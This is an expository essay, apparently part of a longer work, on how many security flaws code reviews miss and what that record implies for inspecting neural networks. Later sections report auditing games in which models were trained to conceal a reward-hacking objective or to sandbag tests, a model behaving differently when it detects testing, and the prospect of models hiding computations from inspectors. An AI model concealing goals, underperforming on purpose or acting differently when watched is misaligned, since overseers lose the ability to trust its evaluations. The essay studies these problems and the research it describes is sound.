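The experiments differ from a professional audit in some ways that raise the share of flaws found and in others that lower it. The participants were mostly ordinary developers reading unfamiliar code, and in the two larger experiments their only reward was a $5 donation to charity. *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans to LLM-generated* (2026) notes that studies often depend on freelancers and volunteers because software developers are particularly hard to recruit. An auditor has specialist knowledge, can spend days on one component and can run the program to test a suspicion. These advantages should make real audits more effective than the experiments suggest.

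Before the 2022 experiment, the researchers gave an early version of the code to two security engineers, and both found both flaws. This is encouraging but limited direct evidence about specialists, because even if each engineer had only a 25% chance of finding a given flaw, both would still find it about one time in sixteen.

The flaws in the experiments were much easier to find than many that survive in practice. They all belonged to known categories, and in the two larger experiments reviewers could find them by reading about 150 lines. To find the OpenBSD and FFmpeg flaws, a reader had to combine several facts that seemed harmless separately. Since 68% of participants never noticed that someone could order minus five days of holiday, almost any reader who isn't already suspicious would probably be very unlikely to find flaws like those in OpenBSD and FFmpeg.

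Flaws are also much rarer in real work than in these experiments, where every participant had at least one vulnerability to find. *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014) found 413 vulnerable changes among 267,046 review requests in ten open-source projects, or about one in 650. Others certainly went unidentified, but a reviewer can still go for months without seeing a vulnerability and may stop expecting one, whereas an auditor starts with the aim of finding some.

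The comparisons within an experiment should therefore carry over better than the percentages. Auditors, too, probably find familiar flaws more easily than unfamiliar ones, and people probably miss more when they are reading for another purpose. But these results don't establish that a professional audit finds 46% or 61% of the flaws in a program.

An organisation can measure its own reviewers' detection rate by testing them on code with known flaws. Harihareswara, in *A Tale Of Code Review Review*, recalls how the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, chose its first security engineer in 2012. Tim Starling, who then did the foundation's security reviews, picked an obscure web application from a Brazilian file-sharing site so that candidates could not look up the answers. He audited it, found twelve vulnerabilities and asked each candidate to find as many as possible. Scores on such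 a test are shares of what one expert found, so a candidate could in principle find a vulnerability that the expert missed.

AI assistance may change all these rates, but experiments on other programming tasks are a poor guide to how. *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans to LLM-generated* cites an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but writing code is different from reviewing it, and AI systems have improved greatly since then. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) studies people who use a language model to repair vulnerabilities, which begins after someone has found the flaw. A reviewer with a modern tool often has to decide which of its warnings are real, and in the search for the FFmpeg flaw, the ratings from tosanjay's tool helped little with this. An experiment on this kind of review would need to count both the real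 flaws that people dismissed and those that neither they nor the tool noticed.

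## Estimating what a review has missed

Experimenters can count a reviewer's misses because they know which flaws the code contains. In ordinary work nobody knows this, so people have to estimate how many flaws remain after a review. They can compare what two reviewers found, look at how often separate people discover the same vulnerability, or have a stronger reader search code that others have already checked. These methods all start from flaws that somebody has found, so they reveal little about flaws that are hard for everyone to see.

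### Comparing two reviewers' lists

Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate animal populations, can also estimate how many flaws a software review has missed. To estimate the number of deer in a forest, biologists catch some, mark them and let them go, then catch a second group. If most of the second group are marked, the first catch probably included most of the deer. Similarly, if most of the flaws found by a second reviewer were also found by the first, the first reviewer probably found most of the flaws.

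Suppose two people review the same program separately. The first finds 20 flaws, the second finds 15, and six flaws appear on both lists.

1. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 20 flaws, or 30%.
2. If the second reviewer did equally well on the flaws that the first one missed, the 15 flaws on the second list are 30% of the total.
3. The total is therefore about 15 / 0.3 = 50.
4. Together the reviewers found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different flaws, so about 21 remain.

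If the reviewers find n₁ and n₂ flaws, with m in common, the estimated total is

n₁ × n₂ / m.

The two reviewers don't have to be equally skilled. Here the first found about 40% of the flaws and the second 30%. But they have to work separately. If they compare notes, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. If one concentrates on passwords and the other on memory errors, their lists will overlap less and the estimate will be too high.

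The estimate is also very sensitive to chance when the numbers are small. If the lists shared four flaws instead of six, the estimated total would be 75, and if they shared eight, it would be 38. Either overlap could easily occur by chance in a program with 50 flaws. If the lists share no flaws, the formula gives no answer.

### Why hard flaws drop out of the estimate

The second step of the calculation assumes that the flaws the first reviewer found are typical of all the flaws in the program. They usually aren't, because any reviewer is most likely to find the flaws that are easy to spot. The second reviewer finds many of the same easy flaws and a much smaller share of the rest.

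The earlier example of 800 ordinary flaws, which each reader has a 30% chance of finding, and 200 hard ones, with a 1% chance, shows how large the error can be. On average, two readers find 242 flaws each and have 72 in common, nearly all of them ordinary. The estimated total is

242 × 242 / 72 = 813,

when the true total is 1,000. The readers have found 412 different flaws between them, so they would conclude that about 400 remain. In fact 588 do. The estimate is close to the number of ordinary flaws, as if most of the hard ones didn't exist. If the hard flaws had been impossible for these readers to find, the estimate would have been 800.

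### Tests of the method

Mills brought the idea into software engineering in 1972, when he proposed planting artificial bugs in a program before testing it. If the testers find half of the planted bugs, they have probably found about half of the real ones too. Later researchers objected that planted bugs are much easier to find than real ones, which would make the testers look better than they are. In 1973 Basin replaced the planted bugs with a second tester.

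Eick and colleagues applied the method to inspections in 1992. They had no document with a known number of defects, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible, and the inspectors thought they did. This was a weak test, because the inspectors didn't know about the defects that all of them had missed. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam tried the method on a text with 38 planted spelling and grammar mistakes, and it underestimated the total.

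The most thorough test was *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2000). It used documents that software professionals at NASA had inspected in two earlier experiments. The documents described what a program should do, such as run a cash machine or support a satellite from the ground. Each contained 15 to 29 known defects, and six to eight people had each inspected it separately. The researchers took every possible pair of inspectors, then every group of three and so on, and compared each group's estimate with the true number of defects.

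| Assumption behind the estimate | Typical error with two inspectors | With three |
|---|---|---|
| All inspectors and all defects are alike | 36% too low | 28% too low |
| Inspectors differ in skill | 45% too low | 34% too low |
| Defects differ in difficulty | 52% too low | 28% too low |

Surprisingly, the last method did worst with two inspectors, even though its assumption is the most realistic of the three. The reason is its formula, the jackknife, which for two inspectors takes the number of defects found and adds half of those that only one person found. In the example of 20 and 15 flaws, the inspectors found 29 different flaws, 23 of them on only one list, so the estimate is 29 + 11.5, or about 40. With two inspectors, the jackknife can therefore never add more than half of what they found, however much they missed. It can add more with more inspectors, and Briand and colleagues recommend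 it for groups of four or five.

A typical error above 20% was considered too large to be useful, and no method was good enough with fewer than four inspectors. A different formula came closer on average but was sometimes far off, and one estimate from three inspectors was fifteen times the true number.

The researchers also tried correcting the estimates by scaling them up. If past estimates had typically been half the true number, for example, they would double the next one. But doubling an estimate also doubles any random error in it, and estimates that had been about right became far too high. The correction didn't work reliably for groups of two or three.

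These results make capture-recapture more useful for warning that many flaws remain than for showing that few do. When two reviewers have searched the same code for the same kinds of flaws and their lists barely overlap, they can be fairly sure that many remain. A large overlap may mean only that both found the easy flaws. The method doesn't help when reviewers find nothing, because they have no lists to compare.

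### How often separate people find the same vulnerability

The same reasoning applies to everyone who searches a widely used program for vulnerabilities. If separate people keep finding the same ones, there are probably few others that such people could find. In a famous example, Codenomicon discovered Heartbleed soon after Google did, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often this happens.

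Much of the research on rediscovery comes from a debate about intelligence agencies, which sometimes keep a vulnerability secret to use it themselves. This secrecy is more dangerous if someone else is likely to find the same flaw. The RAND Corporation study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) used records from a private group that develops exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a vulnerability. The records covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016.

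For each year, Ablon and Bogart calculated the share of the group's secret vulnerabilities that outsiders had found and made public, then removed those before moving on to the next year. The median share was 5.76% for one-year periods and 0.87% for 90-day periods. Over all 14 years, outsiders found and disclosed about 40% of the vulnerabilities.

Herr, Schneier and Morris reported higher rates of rediscovery in *Taking Stock* (2017). They collected 2,679 vulnerabilities, nearly all rated high or critical, from the records of four open-source projects. They counted a vulnerability as rediscovered if at least two separate parties had reported it.

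| Software | Vulnerabilities | Reported by more than one party |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 (10.8%) |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 (14.0%) |
| Android | 352 | 77 (21.9%) |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 (3.5%) |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 (12.7%) |

The first version of this paper, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017), put the rediscovery rate at 15% to 20% within a year. The researchers then found that some of Chrome's "duplicates" were cases where Google's automated fuzzing system, or a single person, had reported the same flaw twice. After checking the records by hand, they lowered the figures for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points. The figure for OpenSSL is probably too low because its records are incomplete, with only Mehta listed as having found Heartbleed.

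### Why the two estimates differ

The studies measured different events. Ablon and Bogart asked how often outsiders found flaws that one skilled and secretive group already knew about. Herr and colleagues counted any case in which two parties reported the same flaw, including an outside researcher and Google's own fuzzers. Many of these people use the same tools on the same popular programs, often for a reward, so they are likely to find the same flaws.

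The vulnerabilities probably differed too. The private group kept flaws that it could turn into working exploits, which may be harder to find than the average reported flaw. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes, gave Herr's team figures consistent with this. People rediscovered 16.9% of its most serious vulnerabilities, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two severity grades.

The time available for rediscovery has the opposite effect. Once a project has published a patch, people have little reason to report the flaw again, so the records that Herr and colleagues used miss most later discoveries. This also makes rediscovery look faster than it is. In both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the duplicates that appeared within a year came in the first month, but later ones were less likely to be recorded.

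The gap between the studies is also smaller than it looks from the headline figures. In another part of their report, Ablon and Bogart estimate that a vulnerability stays out of public view for 6.9 years on average after the private group finds it. If the discovery rate is constant, outsiders find about 13% of the remaining vulnerabilities each year, close to the 12.7% in the other study. The 6.9-year estimate is based on 127 exploits whose vulnerabilities were either still secret or had become public. The 5.76% figure comes from a larger set that also includes vulnerabilities that disappeared when developers rewrote the code and others whose status was unknown. That figure is also a median, so a few years with many rediscoveries hardly affect it.

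Neither figure directly gives the number of flaws that remain. A low rate of rediscovery may mean that many flaws remain or that few people were looking during that time, while a high rate may mean that researchers are searching where others have already found flaws. Herr and colleagues cite two well-known researchers whose published finds in one Microsoft product would lead others to search there. Mehta, too, began reading OpenSSL because of discoveries in similar programs.

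Rediscovery rates also cover only flaws that at least one person has found. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of Chromium and Firefox, uses the probability of rediscovery to measure how hard a flaw is to find. It concludes that finding and patching vulnerabilities makes it harder for attackers to find others. This would be expected if the easiest flaws are found first, and it means that the remaining flaws probably have a lower rediscovery rate than those already found.

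### A stronger reader searches old code

If a new reader finds real flaws in old code, everyone who checked that code before must have missed them. Earlier reviewers therefore missed at least as many flaws as the new reader found. This is true even if some flaws are harder to find than others. The count doesn't set an upper limit, because the new reader may also have missed some.

AI systems have recently made this kind of search possible on a large scale. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues described how they used Claude Mythos Preview, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic, to look for vulnerabilities that nobody had reported:

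1. They put a program and its source code on an isolated system with no internet connection.
2. They had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting bug, and started with the highest-rated files.
3. They started many copies of the model, gave each a different file to concentrate on, and asked it to find a vulnerability.
4. Each copy read the code, formed suspicions and ran the program to test them. It then either reported that it had found nothing or produced a report with an input that demonstrated the flaw.
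5. Another copy of the model checked whether the reported flaw was real and important.
6. Human experts checked the most serious reports before anyone sent them to the program's maintainers.

The team ran this procedure on OpenBSD about a thousand times for less than $20,000 and found the 27-year-old crash and several dozen other problems. The run that found the crash cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it, so the cost of the whole search is the fairer figure. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and found a number of vulnerabilities besides the 16-year-old one.

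This is cheap compared with human inspection. At $100 an hour, $20,000 would pay for 200 hours of work, enough for a team of four to inspect about 3,400 lines at the rates Fagan recommended. The comparison is rough because the model may not have checked every line of OpenBSD equally thoroughly.

Even a thousand runs can leave a lot behind. If a flaw has one chance in a thousand of turning up in any single run, the chance that a thousand independent runs all miss it is

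0.999^1,000 = 37%.

So for every five such flaws the search found, it would miss about three on average. The researchers could have estimated how many flaws remained by having many copies search the same files and counting how often they found the same flaw. Instead, they gave the copies different files to avoid collecting the same bug hundreds of times. This was a sensible way to find more bugs for the money, but it removed most of the overlap needed for an estimate.

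The search also favoured memory errors, which Carlini and colleagues chose partly because Address Sanitizer can confirm them automatically. Tools like this don't flag a program that accepts an order for minus five days of holiday. The results are therefore better evidence about missed memory errors than about flaws like Shellshock, where the program does something unsafe without accessing memory wrongly.

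### From suspicion to patch

Human experts checked 198 of the model's reports before the April announcement. They gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and a rating within one level of it in 98%. This check tested the accuracy of the model's severity ratings, but did not measure how many bugs it had missed.

A larger check followed in May. By then, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company had used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects:

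| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates of every severity | 23,019 |
| Candidates the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| High or critical candidates that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real vulnerabilities | 1,587 (90.6% of those checked) |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 (62.4% of those checked) |

The first number counts candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as distinct crashes or suspected vulnerabilities that no one has assessed yet. The share confirmed as real is high, but the model's severity ratings were less accurate than in April, though the April sample may have contained a different mix of reports. Of the 1,587 real vulnerabilities that the model had rated high or critical, people gave 69% one of those two ratings, so they agreed with the model's exact rating in at most 69% of cases.

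Far fewer flaws had been fixed. On the same date, 1,596 vulnerabilities had been reported to 281 projects and 97 were known to be patched, according to figures that Coopersmith (2026) passed on to the oss-security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 projects and knew of 629 patches, about 12%. The totals now cover several Claude models and include some reports sent unchecked because maintainers asked for them directly. The count of patches is probably too low, since some projects fix flaws without announcing it.

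Finding flaws has become much quicker than dealing with them. Anthropic says a bug of high or critical severity takes two weeks to patch on average. Several maintainers told the company they had far too little time, and some asked it to slow down. They were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-generated reports from others. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, has heard similar complaints from open-source projects and security teams at software companies.

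Two more FFmpeg flaws took longer to report to the maintainers than to patch. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SC8JK49A* (2026) describes an 83-byte video file that makes the program write 18,432 bytes past the end of a buffer. The report took 45 days to reach the maintainers, who patched the flaw seven days later. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-NGTJ413W* (2026) describes an audio decoder that set no upper limit on a count before multiplying it, much as OpenSSH had. That report took 63 days to reach the maintainers, who released a patch 12 days later.

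The delay gives other people time to find the same flaws. VulnCheck counted 18 flaws that projects had already patched before Anthropic reported them. Many people now use similar AI tools on the same code, so rediscovery may become more common than the 2017 studies suggest.

The audio flaw also makes it harder to compare AI with human readers. Anthropic credits Mythos Preview with the discovery, but describes the input that triggers the flaw as generated by a fuzzer. It is unclear whether the model ran the fuzzer itself. For the video flaw, the published record shows a single prepared file running in a fuzzing program. That is a convenient way to demonstrate a crash, but it doesn't show how the flaw was first found. So these discoveries are good evidence of what earlier checks missed, but not all of them came from reading the code better than a person could.

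Most of the people reporting these results have a commercial interest in them. Anthropic sells access to its models and a code-scanning tool, and it hired the outside firms that checked its findings. Its partners on the project include Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products (Anthropic, 2026). VulnCheck's warnings about a flood of vulnerabilities also suit its business. The patches are the strongest evidence, because maintainers gain nothing from fixing a flaw that doesn't exist.

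The closest thing to a direct comparison between a weaker and a stronger reader comes from Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. If the two searches covered much the same code, the earlier one caught at most about 9% of their combined total. The later search may also have taken more effort, so the model may not account for the whole difference.

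According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, Mozilla judged Mythos Preview to be as good as elite security researchers but found that it had uncovered no entirely new classes of vulnerability. So the flaws it found in Firefox seem to have been of kinds that experts already knew, and earlier reviewers had missed individual examples, probably in very large numbers.

### What a clean report proves

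A review that finds nothing is the hardest to interpret. Its value depends on how often the reviewer would have caught a flaw. If 50 of 100 programs have a serious flaw and the reviewer has a 60% chance of finding each one, then on average 20 flawed programs pass along with the 50 sound ones, so a program that passes has a 29% chance (20 in 70) of containing a serious flaw.

This calculation is easier to repeat with odds, which compare the chance that a flaw is present with the chance that it isn't. If the detection probability is d, a clean review multiplies the odds of a flaw by

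1 − d.

Suppose the odds that a piece of code contains a bug are 1 to 1, and a reviewer has a 60% chance of finding the bug if it is there (d = 0.6). A clean review lowers the odds to 0.4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.4 / 1.4, or 29%. This assumes that the reviewer raises no false alarms.

The result depends heavily on the kind of flaw. In the 2022 experiment, reviewers achieved a detection rate of about 60% for the outdated password method when told to look for security problems. Only 3% of the uninstructed reviewers noticed the flaw that wrote personal details to a log. With d = 0.03, a clean review lowers the chance of a flaw from 50% to just over 49%, so it provides almost no evidence about flaws of that kind.

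The result also depends on how likely a serious flaw was before the review. For a small, simple program with a 10% chance of one, a clean review with d = 0.6 lowers the chance to about 4%. For a large C program where the chance was 95%, it is still 88% afterwards, so a reviewer who finds nothing has probably missed a serious flaw.

In practice, nobody knows beforehand what kind of flaw a program has. Suppose that three quarters of serious flaws are familiar ones that each reviewer catches 80% of the time, and the other quarter are of a kind that these reviewers never notice. The average detection rate is still 60%, so the first clean review has the same effect as before. Further reviews have much less:

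| Clean reviews | Chance of a flaw if reviewers catch 60% of every kind | Chance of a flaw if a quarter are invisible to them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| One | 29% | 29% |
| Two | 14% | 22% |
| Three | 6% | 20% |
| Five | 1% | 20% |

In the last column, the chance never falls below 20%, however many similar reviewers approve the program. A different kind of reviewer can still lower it. If three reviews have found nothing, and a fourth reviewer who catches half of the unfamiliar flaws and none of the familiar ones also finds nothing, the chance falls from 20% to about 12%.

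The same arithmetic applies when an AI system reports no flaws. It requires the share of existing flaws that the model catches, separately for each kind of flaw, and Anthropic's published figures don't include this. The 90.6% is the share of checked reports that were real. A model that found 90% of all flaws and one that found 1% could both reach that figure if they were equally careful about what they reported.

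The share of flaws that a review misses is harder to measure when the reviewer is a language model than when it is a person. Carlini and colleagues note that when a model finds an already public vulnerability, it may be reproducing it from its training data. Testers can plant new flaws instead, but these tend to be too easy to find. A better test would use real flaws discovered after the model's training ended. Testers would run the model on the code as it stood before each fix and count how many flaws it missed. This would still leave out the flaws that nobody has found yet.

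## What this record says about inspecting neural networks

Finding nothing dangerous inside a neural network, like finding no flaws in a code review, is reassuring only if the inspector would probably have noticed a problem had there been one. Software has a long record of what skilled readers miss, while neural networks have a very short one. The lessons from code may therefore help in judging inspections of networks, depending on how similar the two kinds of inspection are.

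### A program that nobody wrote

A neural network, such as the language model behind a chatbot, turns an input into an output through a very long calculation. Billions of numbers, called parameters, determine what the calculation does. An automatic training process sets them, and no programmer decides what any one of them is for.

Chris Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), compares studying a network to reverse engineering a compiled program. Compiling turns source code into instructions for the machine, usually without the comments and the names of variables. A reverse engineer has to work out from the instructions alone what the program does. Olah, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, matches the parts of the two tasks like this:

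| Compiled program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| The program's instructions | The parameters |
| The processor that runs them | The network's architecture |
| The contents of memory during a run | The activations, the intermediate results of the calculation |
| A variable | A neuron or a feature |

An instruction such as `y = x + 5` means little to someone who doesn't know what `x` and `y` stand for. A reverse engineer first has to decide which parts of memory belong together as one variable, and then what that variable represents. Olah thinks people who study networks face almost the same problem with activations, and he expected their work to be at least as difficult as reverse engineering a large, complicated program. But he also saw reason for hope, because a network's parameters, like a program's instructions, are a finite description of what it does with every possible input. Having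 such a description is why people can eventually understand large compiled programs without trying every input.

A feature is roughly a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a car in a picture. If every neuron (a single unit of the network) stood for one feature, researchers could list the features by going through the neurons. But networks often store more features than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition. Here is a made-up network that stores three topics in two neurons:

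| Topic of the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 1 | 0 |
| Music | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Law | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To test for a topic, the network multiplies each activation by the number in that topic's row and adds the results. A text about music produces activations of −0.5 and 0.87, so the test for music gives about 1, while the tests for cars and law both give about −0.5, which the network can ignore. A text about music law produces −1 and 0, so the tests for music and law give only 0.5 each. The arrangement works well as long as the topics rarely occur together, but it makes the network harder to inspect, because neuron 1 is active for all three topics and has no single meaning.

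### The hope of a complete list

In 2022, some interpretability researchers hoped to overcome superposition and list every feature in a network. With a complete list, they might be able to show that a model would never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. This idea, called enumerative safety, was especially appealing because it might also reveal dangers nobody had thought to look for. A reviewer working from a list of known mistakes is likely to miss such dangers.

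The researchers knew that a list of features would not be enough, because a model that understands the world has to represent deception even just to follow a detective story. They therefore hoped to show that features related to deception played no part in particular circuits, which are groups of connected features that carry out some step of the model's work.

Researchers are still far from a complete list of a network's features. To find features, they often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite each set of activations as a combination of a few entries from a long list. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei reports that Anthropic, the company he runs, had found more than 30 million features in a medium-sized model, and that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If so, Anthropic's list was at most about 3% complete.

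Listing the features would also not explain the connections between them. Some connections seem to exist only because features share neurons, and researchers have to separate these from the useful ones. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls this a central issue in moving from explaining a model's behaviour on one example to reasoning about the whole model.

Some prominent researchers have since changed their aims. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the company's interpretability team shifted during 2025 from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where it could measure its progress on current models. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, once shared the larger ambition. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast, summarises his view as that the most ambitious version of interpretability is "probably dead".

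Others still pursue a complete understanding of neural networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a programme of "ambitious interpretability" whose supporters argue that only a full understanding can rule out hidden failures. They accept that current tools fall far short, and propose starting with loose measures of success and tightening them as methods improve. Some researchers are also building networks that are easier to read from the start. The survey leaves open whether this can lead to complete understanding.

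### The argument from software

The record of software flaws suggests an argument for caution about inspecting networks:

1. Expert readers of code have missed serious flaws for years.
2. A neural network is harder to read than source code.
3. Therefore, a clean inspection of a network is weaker evidence than a clean code review.

The cases and experiments in earlier sections support the first premise. Olah nearly states the second when he compares a network to a compiled program, which lacks the names and comments that help people read source code. The conclusion is an inference from the two premises.

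The argument also depends on the unstated assumption that problems in a network are harder to find because the network is harder to read. But reading is only one way to find a problem. For example, a single test request that overstated the length of its payload would have exposed Heartbleed.

Some of the evidence for the first premise is also weaker than it looks. Heartbleed and Shellshock are weak evidence of what a thorough search would miss, because few people had searched that code thoroughly. The old flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg are stronger evidence, because specialists had studied or tested that code, and the experiments with known flaws are stronger still.

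### Is a network harder to read than code?

A reader of source code usually knows what the code is for. The reviewer of the heartbeat function, for example, could have compared it with a published standard. The parts of a neural network have no such standard because nobody designs them individually. An inspector has to discover what a part does and then judge whether the network should be doing that.

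Names can also mislead inspectors. The variable `payload` in OpenSSL was poorly named, but names in source code at least come from someone who knew what the variables were meant to hold. In a network, an inspector names each feature by looking at examples of when it is active. Barez and colleagues warn that a plausible name doesn't prove that the network uses the feature as the name suggests.

Anyone with a network's parameters can reproduce every step of its arithmetic as exactly as a program's, but a description of the network in terms of features is only approximate. A sparse autoencoder can reproduce the activations well by a different method from the network's. It may therefore contain circuits the network lacks, or lack circuits the network has. Barez and colleagues conclude that if researchers find no deception circuit in such a substitute, they can't infer that the original has none.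 A software auditor would be in the same position after checking a translation of a program that someone had tested only by comparing its outputs with the original's.

Inspectors also examine only part of a network. Barez and colleagues imagine an inspection that covers 30% of a model's computations and finds no deception circuit. Suppose there was a 50% chance beforehand that the model had one, that it was equally likely to be anywhere, and that the inspectors would certainly recognise it in the part they examined. They would then have a 30% chance of finding a circuit if it existed, so finding none lowers the chance that the model has one from 50% to 0.7 / 1.7, or about 41%. Real inspectors would sometimes fail to recognise a circuit they were looking at, so a clean result from them would lower the chance by less.

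Nanda raises the same difficulty in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), asking how much of a model one would have to understand and whether 99% would be enough. In a comment on the essay, one researcher informally estimated that, as far as they knew, explanations had captured at most about 20–50% of even the tiny parts of a model they were meant to explain. Researchers have no agreed way to measure such a percentage, and Barez and colleagues have to ask their readers to assume that one exists.

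Careful readers can misunderstand even small networks. Barez and colleagues describe a series of studies of networks trained on group operations, which are mathematical rules for combining two things into a third, such as two rotations of a square. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues explained how the networks did this. A year later, Stander and colleagues argued that the explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025, Wu and colleagues found both incomplete and offered a broader account that covered them. These networks had one precisely defined task, so they were far easier to study than a language model. The experts who misread OpenSSL's memory allocator made a comparable mistake, but others could settle that question by studying the code more closely, whereas several explanations of a network can fit all the available evidence.

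The record of software bugs may also be too optimistic a guide to inspecting neural networks, because those bugs were honest mistakes. Barez and colleagues think that sufficiently capable models may learn to store information in ways that are hard to analyze, for instance by spreading a computation across many parts. If this prediction about future models is right, inspectors would have to find something that was adapting to their methods.

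The second premise therefore seems to hold for anyone who tries to understand a network by reading its internals. It does not settle how well inspectors can do with other methods.

### What inspectors can do besides read

Researchers can run a network on any input, record every activation, and change any of them to see what happens. When Anthropic strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This is better evidence of what the feature does than even many examples of text that activates it.

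Researchers have also used such changes to improve safety tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, behaved differently when the conversation contained signs of a test, which made the results of safety tests hard to interpret. Researchers found a pattern of activations linked to the model's awareness of being tested and suppressed it to see how the model behaved without that awareness. They didn't need a full explanation of how the model recognised tests. A simple method had worked better than more complex ones, and Nanda (2025) cited the case in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to argue for research with concrete goals.

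Programmers can experiment on code too, so the ability to experiment on a network is an advantage over reading code but not over testing it. These experiments also share software testing's main weakness. A researcher who never tries the input that triggers a harmful behaviour may never see it, just as developers who tested ordinary heartbeats never saw Heartbleed. Looking inside the network can sometimes help. In a 2024 study cited by Barez and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues used activations to detect a hidden behaviour of a kind that standard tests had missed.

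Inspectors may also have a narrower task than code auditors, who want to find every serious vulnerability. An inspector might only want to know whether a model is concealing a goal. Code reviewers did much better when they were simply told to look for security problems.

But "no deception" covers much more than it seems to, because a model could mislead people in many ways, through features with harmless-looking names. Barez and colleagues give the example of a safety team that examines the 1,000 features most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds no cause for concern, and misses an ordinary-looking feature that contributes to deception. They recommend reporting exactly what the search covered, such as the connections with the top 10% of scores for influence on the output. Such a report is more useful than a general assurance because readers can also see what nobody checked.

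The size of the task matters less if AI systems do the reading. In a common procedure, one model reads texts that strongly activate a feature and proposes a meaning for it. A second model uses that meaning to predict the feature's activation on new texts, and researchers compare the predictions with the real activations. Models can repeat this for millions of features, far more than people could examine.

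Barez and colleagues point out that an AI reader may also repeat a systematic error in every explanation it writes, so adding more copies of it would help little. They suggest that people check a random sample of the explanations, perhaps 5%. For 30 million features, that would be 1.5 million explanations. At one minute each, checking them would take 25,000 hours, or about 12 years of full-time work for one person. A much smaller sample could measure how often the explanations are wrong, but it probably wouldn't include the few features that matter most.

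### Searching for a planted objective

For neural networks, the closest equivalent of a known-flaw experiment is an auditing game. One group trains a model to have a hidden objective or behaviour, and another group tries to discover it.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game in 2025. They trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it, then trained it to conceal that objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective investigated the model with different techniques. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. Amodei seems to describe the same experiment in his essay, and says that some of the successful teams made good use of interpretability tools.

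Three out of four is encouraging but doesn't establish a detection rate. With only four teams, the result is consistent with a true success rate from about 19% to 99%. All four teams studied the same model, so the result might have been different with another objective. The game included no harmless models, so it didn't measure how often teams would report a hidden objective that wasn't there.

The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). It gave a team of three or four people five models, two of which deliberately did worse on some tests than they could. This is called sandbagging, and it could make a dangerous model look safe. The other three models were harmless, but the designers had given them odd habits that might look suspicious.

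After 160 person-hours, the investigators had classified only one of the five models correctly. They had identified one of the two sandbagging models, missed the other and wrongly suspected all three harmless ones. In a second phase, with another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further, they found the sandbagging model they had missed but still misjudged three of the five.

During the first phase, the investigators used probes, which are simple detectors for a particular pattern in a model's activations. The probes correctly pointed to deception in one sandbagging model and were more effective than studying its outputs. But the harmless models' odd behavior caused false alarms, and the investigators found the results hard to trust. Taylor and colleagues caution that a single team and a handful of models are too few for reliable detection rates. The designers were also trying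 to defeat the investigators, so problems that arise by accident may be easier to find.

Removing the underperformance was easier than detecting it. Training on one correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models on that test. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Similarly, Bash's developers put the parser out of reach of web visitors without first finding all its bugs. Taylor and colleagues warn that models that underperform for other reasons may not respond as well to this training.

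### Fifty-six models and an AI investigator

Human auditing games are hard to repeat because people who know the answer can't play again. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent and gave it 56 models to investigate. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing sources on AI safety. They trained four models for each behaviour. They taught the behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used either a weaker or a stronger method to stop the model from revealing it.

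The agent could always chat with the model, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right. They repeated each test 16 times.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. With the best tool it succeeded in 58.0%. That tool used another AI model to write many openings of texts, which the model under investigation then continued. It worked entirely through inputs and outputs. The tools that examined or changed activations did less well, and their value depended on how the researchers had trained the models:

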